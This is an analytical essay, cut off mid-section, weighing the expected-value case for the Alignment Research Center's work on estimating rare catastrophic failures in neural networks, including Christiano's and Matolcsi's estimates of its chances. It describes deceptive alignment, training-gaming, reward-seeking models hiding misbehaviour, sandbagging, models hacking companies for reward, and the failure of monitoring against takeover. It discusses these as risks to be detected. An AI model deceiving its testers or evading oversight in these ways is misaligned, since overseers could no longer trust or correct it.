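# The expected-value case for funding long-shot theory on rare AI failures

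## The research bet and the terms of an expected-value argument

An expected-value argument judges a project by the value of success multiplied by its probability. People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, use such arguments to defend research that will probably fail. Drug companies reason the same way, accepting that most candidate drugs will fail because the few that work can pay for the rest. The argument is harder to apply in AI safety, where the payoff is a lower risk of catastrophe, there is no past record from which to estimate the chance of success, and the estimates usually come from the researchers themselves.

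The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a useful case because people there have put numbers on their own chances of success. ARC is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. He had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to METR's short staff biography, *Paul Christiano*. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. ARC also had a team, ARC Evals, that tested finished models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and in December it became the separate nonprofit METR. The theory group remains at ARC.

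The Alignment Research Center has a reputation for abstraction even within AI safety, as a visitor noted in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Its working method partly explains this. The center says on its website that it rejects an algorithm as soon as anyone can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually break down. This lets a few people consider many ideas on paper without building any of them. The center also acknowledges that the method may pass over approaches that would work on realistic models.

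ARC is currently researching how to estimate a neural network's rate of catastrophic failure from its internals, without waiting for a failure to turn up in tests.

### Why sampling misses a rare failure

The usual way to learn how a network behaves is to run it on randomly drawn inputs and average the results. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this procedure is so natural that people rarely question it. There is little reason to question it for ordinary purposes. For example, a developer can find out whether a model answers arithmetic questions correctly 90% or 95% of the time by testing it on a few hundred questions.

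Sampling can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion. A tester who runs it a million times has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures and recording a failure rate of zero, the same result as for a model that never fails. Even a billion runs would miss the failure about 37% of the time. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the true probability is well below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20.

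Wu and Hilton call this problem low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs x, and a test C that returns 1 if the model's output has some property and 0 if it does not, the task is to efficiently estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. In their experiments, the property was that a small language model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). To get true values to compare their estimates against, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. This was feasible because the models had only one, two or four layers. Nobody could run a large model that many times if each run were a long task.

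A failure too rare to appear in testing can still matter, partly because customers use a model far more than developers test it. If developers test a model on ten million inputs and customers then run it on ten billion, a one-in-a-billion failure has about a 1% chance of appearing in the tests and should occur about ten times in use. Parulekar and Liu (2026), writing from outside ARC, make the same argument in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and put the range where plain sampling becomes infeasible at 10^-5 to 10^-9. The inputs also change after testing, so a failure that is rare on test inputs may be common on the inputs that users send, particularly if some of those users are looking for it.

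Developers can already partly address rare failures by deliberately searching for bad inputs (red-teaming) and training the model on whatever they find. A search can also yield a probability estimate if the searcher corrects for having looked where failures are most likely. Wu and Hilton found that such estimates beat both plain sampling and their own early attempts to extrapolate from the network's internal activity. That result counts against ARC's approach, at least as it stood in 2024. But search-based estimates depend on finding bad inputs, which is not always feasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces one chosen code is computationally infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the function behaves as if it were random and each code is about equally likely.

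ARC wants methods that hold up in the worst case, which includes models that hide their failures as well as unlucky inputs. A capable system with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspects it is in training and act on those aims later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the model would be responding to whatever distinguishes test inputs from real ones.

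The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which Mark Xu published in September 2024, explains why a probability estimate might help even here. A deceptive model has to judge whether it is being tested, and it will occasionally be wrong. Those mistakes may be too rare for testers to find, but they would still give the deceptive model a much higher probability of catastrophe than an honest one, because catastrophic actions are complicated and an honest model would hardly ever produce one by accident. A rough estimate would be enough to tell the two apart. Xu concedes that this argument does not cover a model waiting for one specific input that the testers do not know about or cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. To cover that case, the estimate would have to draw on everything the model itself knows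 about its future inputs.

### Estimating from structure

ARC's standard illustration of the alternative comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a progress report that Eric Neyman wrote in November 2025. Imagine a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic. Someone examines the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three separate conditions all hold. Further study of the model and its inputs shows that the three conditions are independent, so that the presence of one makes the others no more likely. Each holds on one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then

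10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

Seeing such an event by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, or more than 31,000 years at a million runs per second. Someone who knows the structure only needs to measure the three conditions separately, at about a million runs each, which takes three seconds at the same speed.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10^-6, a trillion times higher than the estimate. This error is dangerous because a model that was trying to cause harm would have reason to bring about all three at once. In Neyman's example, the analyst has learned from the structure of the system that the conditions are independent, and finding out such facts reliably is most of the research problem. The example also still uses sampling to measure each condition, which ARC would like to avoid.

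ARC wants to replace sampling with a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from the model's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule, which Mike Winer gives in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole model and to every component.

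Neyman gives the example of a network whose inputs are strings of n bits, so that there are 2^n possible inputs. A simple preliminary analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested. A sampling estimator would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2^n, which for 20-bit inputs is about 0.0001, because it counts the hundred inputs it has checked and leaves its estimate for all the others at 0. This seems perverse if the network always outputs 1. ARC responds that in such a case there will be a short reason why it does, and that the estimator should answer 1 only when given that reason. This design is deliberate, because an estimator that generalised from good behaviour on a hundred inputs would be easily fooled by a model that behaves well only when watched.

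ARC calls the description that contains such reasons an explanation, or in older texts a heuristic argument. An ARC explanation is a formal object that an algorithm uses to produce the estimate. The word is misleading in its ordinary sense, because the object may be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read. Most research on the insides of neural networks aims instead at partial descriptions that people can follow.

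The conjecture that now guides the work is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any network design there is a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the particular network, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. The estimator must match or beat this error in about the same time for every ε, and the explanation must not be much longer than the network's list of parameters. Because an explanation could otherwise simply contain the answer, ARC's full version requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the same network.

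Neyman illustrates why this should be possible with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the discrepancy. ARC reasons that if the discrepancy is too large to be chance, something in the circuit's structure causes it, and an explanation can identify that cause. For example, the output may depend on only ten of the bits, and the circuit may happen to give 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% is then an accident. An explanation can identify the ten bits, but the estimator still has to check the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle requires only that the estimator match sampling. The practical hope is that an estimator able to match sampling everywhere would beat it by a wide margin on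 trained networks, which are full of structure.

That hope goes beyond the conjecture, and so does the assumption that anyone can find the explanations, because the basic principle is only that they exist. Neyman therefore states a second version in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes a similar amount of time, roughly doubling the cost of making the model. The evidence so far is strongest for networks with random weights, where Wu and colleagues have outperformed sampling, but the networks that could do harm are trained.

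### From an estimator to an aligned model

ARC plans to watch a model during training, turn what it finds into explanations, and use them to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Because a good estimate does not by itself make the model safe, ARC would then train the model to lower the estimate. Winer lists what this plan would require and is candid about how much of it is missing.

1. An estimator that works across many kinds of network. This is where ARC has made most of its progress.
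2. A way to find structure as training creates it and pass it to the estimator. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be in that condition, studying the finished network would be hopeless, which is why ARC wants to watch the training. Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.
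3. A way to handle real data. No amount of deduction will show how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers and nothing has shaped the world in that way. It has spent little time on the details.
4. A target to align to, meaning a mathematically defined score for good and bad outcomes. A catastrophe detector would be a simple version. Xu's default proposal is to build one from a weaker, trusted AI system with extra time and tools, and he notes that a much smarter model might find harmful actions that such a checker has no chance of recognising. Winer calls the choice of target the most neglected part of the agenda.
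5. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Winer marks as optional. It would flag an output that looks good but came about by a different mechanism than usual.

Anomaly detection was central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plans for some years. Paul Christiano introduced it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. Suppose an AI system predicts that a vault's security cameras will still show a diamond in an hour. Usually it predicts this because the diamond will be there, but it might sometimes do so because a thief is going to tamper with the cameras, and the pictures would be identical. If researchers could explain the prediction in the usual case, they could ask whether the same explanation applies in a new one. By 2024 ARC was treating anomaly detection and low probability estimation as two uses for the same explanations, as Jacob Hilton described in ARC's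 *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. Low probability estimation has fared better since. Winer reports that nobody has managed to turn anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

When people at ARC estimate their chance of success, the estimate depends on which of these steps they count. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, defines the organisation's most ambitious goals as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. In the debate over ARC, "full success" means achieving these goals. It includes the estimator, the search for structure and the handling of real data, but not the target or anomaly detection, so ARC could fully succeed by this definition and still have work to do before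 anyone had an aligned model.

A project can be a long shot even if no single step looks very unlikely to succeed. If the estimator, the search for structure and the handling of real data each had an even chance of working, given success at the earlier steps, the chance of all three working would be one in eight.

### The terms of the argument

Whether a bet like this deserves someone's career or a funder's money depends on more than the odds. The considerations that people bring to it fit into one formula:

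value = (chance of full success × counterfactual share × payoff) + value of partial products − opportunity cost

In a hypothetical case, five mathematicians are deciding whether to spend three years on a method for exposing hidden failures in AI systems. They believe the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%.

The researchers put their chance of full success at 5%. This is a named person's considered guess at a particular date. Failure would not show that the guess was wrong, because projects with a 5% chance of success usually fail, as do those with a 0.5% chance.

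The payoff is what full success would achieve. The mathematicians think their method would lower the risk from 10% to 6%, a reduction of 4 percentage points. A figure like this has to allow for whatever could still go wrong after the research succeeds, including AI developers declining to use the method.

The counterfactual share is the fraction of the chance of success that exists only because this team does the work now. The mathematicians estimate a 2.5% chance that, without them, another group or an AI system a few years later would solve the problem. Their work adds 2.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 5%, so the counterfactual share is one half.

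Partial products are useful results that the research produces even if it never fully succeeds, such as a better way to test small models. The team values these at 0.02 percentage points of risk reduction.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same people, money or time. The mathematicians could instead join a group that monitors existing AI systems, where they expect to reduce the risk by 0.05 points. People easily confuse opportunity cost with the counterfactual share, which depends on what would happen to the problem if the team didn't work on it.

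The first part of the formula comes to 0.05 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.10 points. Adding the partial products and subtracting the opportunity cost leaves 0.07 points in favour of the project. The answer is sensitive to almost everything that went into it:

| Assumption | Net value, in percentage points of risk |
|---|---|
| As stated | +0.07 |
| Chance of full success is 1%, not 5% | −0.01 |
| Counterfactual share is one tenth, not one half | −0.01 |
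| Partial products are worth nothing | +0.05 |
| The monitoring job would reduce risk by 0.15 points | −0.03 |

With the other figures unchanged, the team breaks even at a 1.5% chance of success. Two people who put the chance at 5% and 10% could therefore both recommend the project, but if they put it at 1% and 2%, only the second would. The mathematicians could also agree on the odds and still make different choices because one of them has a better job offer.

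Christiano, who puts ARC's chance of full success at about 10%, expects its next few years of work to reduce risk by "a couple percent", which he illustrates with a fall from 20% to 19.6%. This is a relative fall of 2%, or 0.4 percentage points. Reading "a couple percent" as two percentage points would overstate the benefit he has in mind by a factor of five.

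## Paul Christiano's return to ARC at a 10% chance of success

Christiano gave these figures in *Returning to ARC*, a post from the summer of 2026 announcing that he was returning as executive director. He planned to focus on ARC's research for the next six months, and Jacob Hilton would stay on as vice-president of research.

This was the second time that Christiano had left more practical work for theory. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He said in his *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in spring 2021, that he had left the company largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems. He founded ARC and later ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. He could have had many other jobs in 2026, and he wrote the post partly to explain why he was turning them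 down for a project that he expected to fail.

### Why existing methods might break down

When a model misbehaves in training, developers penalise the behaviour and train the model further. Christiano worries that the model may learn only to avoid the penalty. A reward-seeking model has a reason to misbehave wherever nobody will notice, and a sufficiently powerful one could protect its reward by stopping people from noticing or correcting anything. A deceptively aligned model with long-term goals might appear to behave even better, and further training would make it more capable without changing its goals. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that today's models can already recognise a test (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

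Christiano divides most current alignment research into three kinds of work, and he thinks all three could fail together:

- Some researchers adjust the training process so that good behaviour carries over to new situations. None of these adjustments will help if very capable models always end up "training-gaming", meaning that they do whatever training is most likely to reward.
- Others build monitoring and controls so that a takeover attempt would fail. These stop working once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when another AI system, which they also cannot trust, points it out.
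- A third group tries to detect misalignment. Detection can justify regulation or a delay, but it leaves developers with the same two kinds of remedy.

He puts the chance that these methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, he defined "break down" to mean that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. This excludes cases where a method would have worked but a developer applied it carelessly.

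The 20–30% is therefore different from the chance of a takeover, although Christiano's estimate for that happens to be similar. AI could take over even if adequate methods existed, because nobody used them well enough. People could also survive a breakdown by finding a new method or by agreeing not to build systems they cannot control.

One commenter thought 20–30% was far too low, arguing that developers mostly just do more reinforcement learning with some adjustments to the rewards, and supervise their models so badly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking other companies. Christiano replied that he counts such adjustments as existing methods and gives them a better chance of helping. Neither had evidence to settle the matter. If the commenter is right, the world is in more danger and the case for ARC is stronger, because people are more likely to need an alternative.

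Christiano's later remarks are also hard to reconcile with a figure as low as 20–30%. In *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, the introduction to an interview published on 16 November, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Three independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works, which matches the summer estimate. But Christiano had stressed that the approaches are likely to fail together, and if they always did, the combined chance would be only 40%. He may think that they are partly independent, or that superintelligence is a harder test than "broadly superhuman AI". He may also have become more pessimistic since the summer.

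### What a backup is worth

Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan in case more conventional methods fail. A backup's value depends on its chance of working if those methods fail, which can be very different from its overall chance of working.

If existing methods fail in 250 of 1,000 possible futures, a project with a 10% chance of success, unrelated to how those methods fare, would succeed in 25 of those 250. A second project might also succeed in 100 of the 1,000 futures but rely on the same assumptions as the existing methods. If 95 of its successes come in futures where those methods work anyway, it helps in only 5 of the futures that need a backup. The first project is then worth five times as much as a backup, even though both have a 10% chance of success.

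ARC hopes its work will be like the first project because it would change what training measures. Ordinary training scores a model on what it does with the training examples. Two models that behave identically on those examples get the same score, even if one would later turn against its users. Researchers who want the better one can change the model's design or the order of the examples and hope that this makes training more likely to produce it. Christiano wants the score itself to include an estimate of what the model would do in situations that developers cannot stage. A model that was only pretending to behave well would then score worse, because the estimate would come from how the model works inside. He says he cares most that such a method would probably work even if training reliably produces models that game it.

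Another commenter asked why a model would not learn to game the estimator too. Christiano answered that ARC would analyse any proposed method assuming the model is an adversary trying to get a good score, and would check that the method still leads to good behaviour. That is the right standard, but ARC does not yet have a complete method to test against it, so the independence of ARC's approach from the others is still a design goal.

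Even a method that met the standard could fail for lack of time, as could the rest of the field's work. Very fast AI progress would give developers less time to make existing methods work and ARC less time to finish. Christiano gives only an overall 10% chance, but suppose ARC's chance is 5% in the 250 futures where existing methods break down and nearly 12% in the others, which still averages to 10%. ARC would then help in 12 or 13 of the futures that need it, about half as many as before.

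Christiano doubts that researchers would have enough time to find something new if they waited for existing methods to fail. He expects that efforts to slow AI down would buy months or years, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not even after dramatic evidence of danger. People would be busy with emergencies during that time, and the AI systems helping them might produce "slop", his term for conceptual work that looks good but isn't. He also expects to learn little from watching the methods fail. In his view, a model that would try to take over a government involves nothing conceptually new compared with one that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. He points out that his 2016 description of how transformative AI might be built still fits the AI of 2026, which suggests that researchers can usefully prepare years ahead.

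This is his case for a substantial counterfactual share. It is persuasive about the value of starting early, but much less so about the value of ARC in particular, since another group could also start early. Christiano recognises that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks resemble ARC's agenda and deserve the same analysis. He thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to work, but admits he is biased about this.

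### Two bets and a deadline

ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls and finds that they unexpectedly favour one side of the table, or runs a search algorithm they expected to work 1% of the time and sees it work 99% of the time. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood what was going on well enough for their analysis to match the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this belief the "no coincidence principle".

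Neural networks are the main exception so far. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves simple maths problems, but they can't predict the rate by analysing the network. ARC hypothesises that networks differ from the other systems only in being much more complex. Christiano thinks this first bet is very likely to be right.

The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Working by hand, mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts a network's weights during training, now finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes a similar process could find the explanations. Christiano puts the odds at "less than 50-50".

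The history of mathematics supports the second bet less well than the first. Mathematicians mostly notice patterns that people can understand, so it is unsurprising that people could later explain them, but gradient descent is not limited to such patterns. Christiano told a commenter that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained networks, would be "a huge milestone". One of those models has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions.

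Christiano does not put exact numbers on these bets, but plausible ones show what he has to believe to give full success a 10% chance. If the first bet has a 90% chance of being right and the second has a 40% chance, there is a 36% chance that both are right. Full success also requires ARC to find the methods, extend them to real-world data and finish before AI makes its researchers obsolete. For the overall chance to be 10%, ARC must have about a 28% chance of doing all three if both bets are right.

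If the second bet has only a 20% chance of success, the rest must have a 56% chance of going right for the total to reach 10%. If the second bet's chance is below about 11%, the total cannot reach 10% even if the rest is certain to go right.

The numbers are consistent, but 28% is a lot to expect of a small group that has yet to explain a network with a few hundred parameters. The two bets are about what is possible, so Christiano could be right about both and still be too optimistic about how quickly ARC can achieve it.

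The deadline looked closer by November, when Christiano told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. If ARC had a 10% chance of success with several years to work and a 2% chance with only one, a one-in-three chance of the short deadline would make its overall chance about 7%. Faster AI progress could also help ARC, which was already hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible, but the resulting systems could help others solve the problem without ARC.

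### From 10% to 0.4 percentage points

*Returning to ARC* gives no numbers for most of the steps between the chance of success and the final benefit. Christiano writes that success would cut takeover risk "by a lot" and that ARC's doing the work now "significantly increases" the chance of success. He expects these effects, together with some smaller benefits, to reduce takeover risk by 2% of its original level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

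If the smaller benefits are ignored, the missing numbers must satisfy

0.10 × counterfactual share × fraction of risk removed = 0.02,

so the counterfactual share multiplied by the fraction of risk removed is 0.2. For illustration, the share could be 0.4 and the fraction 0.5. ARC's work would then raise the chance of success from 6% to 10%, and success would halve the risk of takeover. This split is hypothetical, and 0.25 and 0.8 would fit equally well. But neither number can be greater than 1, so neither can be less than 0.2. Anyone who thinks that success would remove only a tenth of the risk has to reject Christiano's conclusion, even if they accept his 10%, unless the smaller benefits are large.

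The table starts from the illustrative split and changes one input at a time. The results are reductions in takeover risk, in percentage points.

| Input | Starting value (reduction 0.4) | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of full success | 10% | 1%: 0.04 | 20%: 0.8 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.4 | 0.1: 0.1 | 0.8: 0.8 |
| Fraction of risk removed | 0.5 | 0.2: 0.16 | 0.8: 0.64 |
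| Takeover risk at the start | 20% | 10%: 0.2 | 40%: 0.8 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, halving any of them halves the result, but some inputs could be much further off than others. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous enough to work on will probably put the starting risk within a factor of a few of 20%. The chance of full success could easily be a tenth or a hundredth of Christiano's figure, and there is no track record to check it against. The conclusion is therefore most sensitive to the 10%, and next to the counterfactual share, which could be close to zero if someone else would soon solve the problem.

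Errors can also compound. If Christiano were too optimistic by a factor of two about each of the four inputs, the benefit would be 0.025 points, a sixteenth of his estimate. This is a realistic worry when the person making all the estimates has also chosen to work on the project.

### How much risk success would remove

If ARC's work is a backup that helps only when existing methods break down, it can remove only part of the risk. Suppose that existing methods break down in 25% of futures and that AI takes over in 40% of those. Those takeovers account for 10 percentage points of the 20% risk. The other 10 points come from futures in which existing methods could have worked but nobody applied them well enough. A perfect backup would therefore remove half the risk. A backup that prevented only half of the takeovers that follow a breakdown would remove a quarter, and the benefit of ARC's work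 in the illustrative case would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 points.

Christiano is careful about what full success would provide. When a commenter asked what an explanation of a chess-playing AI would look like if no person could read it, he answered that it should let an estimator predict how often the AI wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. The estimator would never report that the AI was not trying to win. But if the AI had decided to play badly in certain games, the estimator would give it a lower chance of winning them, because a complete explanation has to include whatever makes the AI play well when it tries.

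He would use the same approach to detect a takeover. Developers would ask the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model can take over in a way that an investigation would miss. Christiano suggests asking instead about a much more thorough investigation, conducted at the most damning moment and after all the AI systems have been shut down. He thinks good answers to such questions would provide most of what people want from alignment, but describes the result as "far from bulletproof".

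One commenter objects at length that nobody can tell from a model's internals whether it is aligned, because alignment depends on what people meant, what they would accept and what happens in the world afterwards. The same act can be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another. Christiano concedes part of this, saying that ARC is still working on questions with precise definitions and that his ideas for handling things without a good definition are "far from a complete story". The objection counts more against the hope of a fully aligned assistant than against the hope of preventing a takeover. The commenter accepts that explanations could give strong assurance on narrower questions, such as whether a system had concealed information or taken an irreversible action without permission. An estimator that covered only these questions could still remove a good part of the risk.

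Other readers asked whether the plan would work for models that keep learning after release, or for many AI agents interacting over long periods. Both could reduce the payoff. An estimate describes the model as developers analysed it, so they would have to keep updating the estimate if the model kept learning. One reader pointed out that compact explanations of how AI systems work might help people build more capable systems. Christiano doesn't visibly account for that possibility in his figure of 0.4 points.

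Success would also do nothing unless AI developers used the method. The plan Mike Winer describes for the Alignment Research Center starts during training, so an outside inspector who received only the finished model could not carry it out. Developers would have to build the method into their most valuable training runs, at perhaps twice the usual cost.

Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training itself. Limiting cost in this way makes developers more likely to adopt ARC's method, but it also makes the research harder because it rules out some methods that would work. Christiano also thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work and that developers will fail to use them well enough. Such developers might also neglect ARC's method. If developers adopted it in only half the cases where it mattered, the benefit would halve.

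Christiano has since gained some influence over one of these developers. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a report for a Ukrainian news site. His position could help get a proven method adopted. But release decisions come after training, and Christiano is especially worried about AI that speeds up AI research, which a company can use without releasing it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he accepted the seat for the chance to improve OpenAI's oversight of its risks, and does not mention ARC.

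### The work he gave up

Christiano himself makes the best argument against his choice. AI developers are not yet pushing existing methods to their limits, and he thinks that doing so could significantly reduce the chance of a takeover. He calls this "one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC". He says technical people should, by default, work on reducing the risk in the 70–80% of futures where existing methods can work. He also thinks the large majority of alignment work should be building scientific understanding, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods. His reasoning therefore supports having an organisation like ARC, but not moving most of the field into one.

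Someone deciding whether to join ARC also needs to estimate how much they would add to its work, because Christiano's 0.4 points are the benefit of the whole organisation's work over several years. In the illustrative case, ARC raises the chance of success from 6% to 10%. If the chance would have reached 9% under Hilton without Christiano, his return adds one percentage point, which reduces takeover risk by 0.1 points.

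A job improving existing methods would match this if it removed 1% of the 10 points of risk that come from using those methods badly. It is hard to say whether Christiano could do that, but he is better placed than most, having led alignment at OpenAI and run safety at a government institute. Such a job may be worth much less for a young mathematician with no influence over AI companies, so ARC could be the better choice at the same odds. Christiano's recommendation that people who care about AI safety consider ARC may therefore be good advice for many of them, whether or not he was right to return.

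When he returned to ARC, Christiano kept some time for advising governments and AI developers, including one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute where he had worked. He also planned to hire a chief of staff to manage almost everything at ARC except the direction of its research. He later took the board seat, and in November he gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he opened the first by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". These outside commitments lower the opportunity cost of leading ARC, but they also leave him less time for the research that was supposed to be his reason for returning.

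Christiano's estimates of the danger have become more specific since the summer. In the September statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, while warning that these numbers were a personal belief and not the result of a precise model. In the interview with Patel, he said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This need not mean that his estimate had risen, since 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He also said that the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises that case as a 50% chance that things end disastrously.

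Slow research is less attractive if the danger comes sooner. In the September figures, 4 of the 15 percentage points of risk over three years fall in the first year, when ARC is least likely to have anything ready. Work that can help within months, such as improving security at AI companies, becomes more attractive by comparison. In the interview, Christiano argued that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

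A pause would also improve ARC's prospects. If ARC has a 2% chance of success with one year to work and a 10% chance with several, a pause that provided those years would make success five times as likely. A pause is worth more if someone uses it to develop new methods. Christiano's policy work and research therefore compete for his time but make each other more valuable, so splitting his time between them may be better than comparing them as separate jobs suggests. He can change the split later. He has said he may return to more advisory work, and he thinks that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

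## David Matolcsi's departure from ARC at a probability near zero

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left more than a year before Christiano returned, because he had become very sceptical that ARC's plan could work. He puts the chance of full success at "~0%". He says people at ARC usually put it at 10–20%, so Christiano's 10% is at the bottom of their range.

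Matolcsi's estimate is lower than his former colleagues' partly because of who stays at ARC. He believes they would find other work if they were as pessimistic as he is. If people leave when their estimates fall low enough, those who remain will tend to report estimates high enough to justify staying, whatever the true odds.

Matolcsi set out his doubts in three posts on the forum LessWrong, dated 30 April, 1 May and 2 May 2025 on its index page, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. ARC supported the project and recommends the posts on its website to readers who want to understand objections to its vision. Matolcsi had volunteered to write about ARC's plans soon after joining, but kept putting it off because he could not describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu. He warns that the posts may still misrepresent the plans. His estimate therefore deserves somewhat less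 weight, since Christiano and Xu may have had answers that he did not follow. But the plan also looks worse if a researcher could work on it full time for 15 months without fully understanding it.

In 2026, after returning to ARC, Christiano replied to the first post. He wrote that ARC's answers to most of Matolcsi's questions were now "much bolder: less ambiguous, more falsifiable", and that this would help ARC succeed or fail faster. Matolcsi thanked him but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage. His near-zero estimate therefore applies to the plan as it stood in early 2025.

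### Facts that a model has simply learned

Matolcsi's greatest fear is that some of a neural network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training data. Explaining why they did would require the history of the 2008 election, which is not in the network. ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity, which an explanation has to take as given.

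It is hard to decide what an explanation can take as given. It could also assume that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, since that was true throughout testing, but then it would be useless because it would equally fit a model that was only pretending. ARC therefore needs a rule that lets explanations treat "Obama" as a brute fact but requires them to give a reason for good behaviour. Matolcsi noticed that when ARC's researchers got stuck on a hard question, they often put it aside to wait for a solution to this one.

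Estimates of rare failures have the same problem. Suppose an explanation shows that a model fails catastrophically only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three will occur together in 8 prompts in a trillion if the properties are independent, but in 1 in 5,000 if they always coincide. The true rate depends on the people writing the prompts, so it can't be determined by analyzing the network alone. ARC held that an estimate needs to be only as well informed as the model. Matolcsi says he tried hard for a year to understand what that meant and still can't explain it.

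In his reply, Christiano distinguishes computation from data. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as one chess program playing another. In 2025 it would have accepted an explanation that assumed a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano calls this scary in hindsight, because an explanation that can assume a queen's value might as well assume that the model tells the truth. ARC now expects to work out how much losing a queen hurts a program's chances against a particular opponent.

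For real-world inputs, Christiano would accept the simplest facts from which the network's behaviour follows. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. The preference for simple facts therefore rules out assuming that the world happens to supply only inputs on which the model behaves well, because specifying those inputs would require describing the whole model.

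This is a clearer answer than the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had in 2025, though ARC has not tested it. Mike Winer of ARC says that nobody there used to know how to approach real-world data, but that the problem is now a set of bounded technical questions they have not got around to. Christiano is willing to postpone that work because he expects that if ARC fails, it will also fail on networks in well-defined computational settings, where real-world data could not explain the failure.

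### Choosing what to explain

In 2025, ARC planned for its automatic search to explain the most important parts of a model's behaviour first and stop when its computing budget ran out. This plan required a definition of "important", and Matolcsi thought nobody at ARC knew how to provide one.

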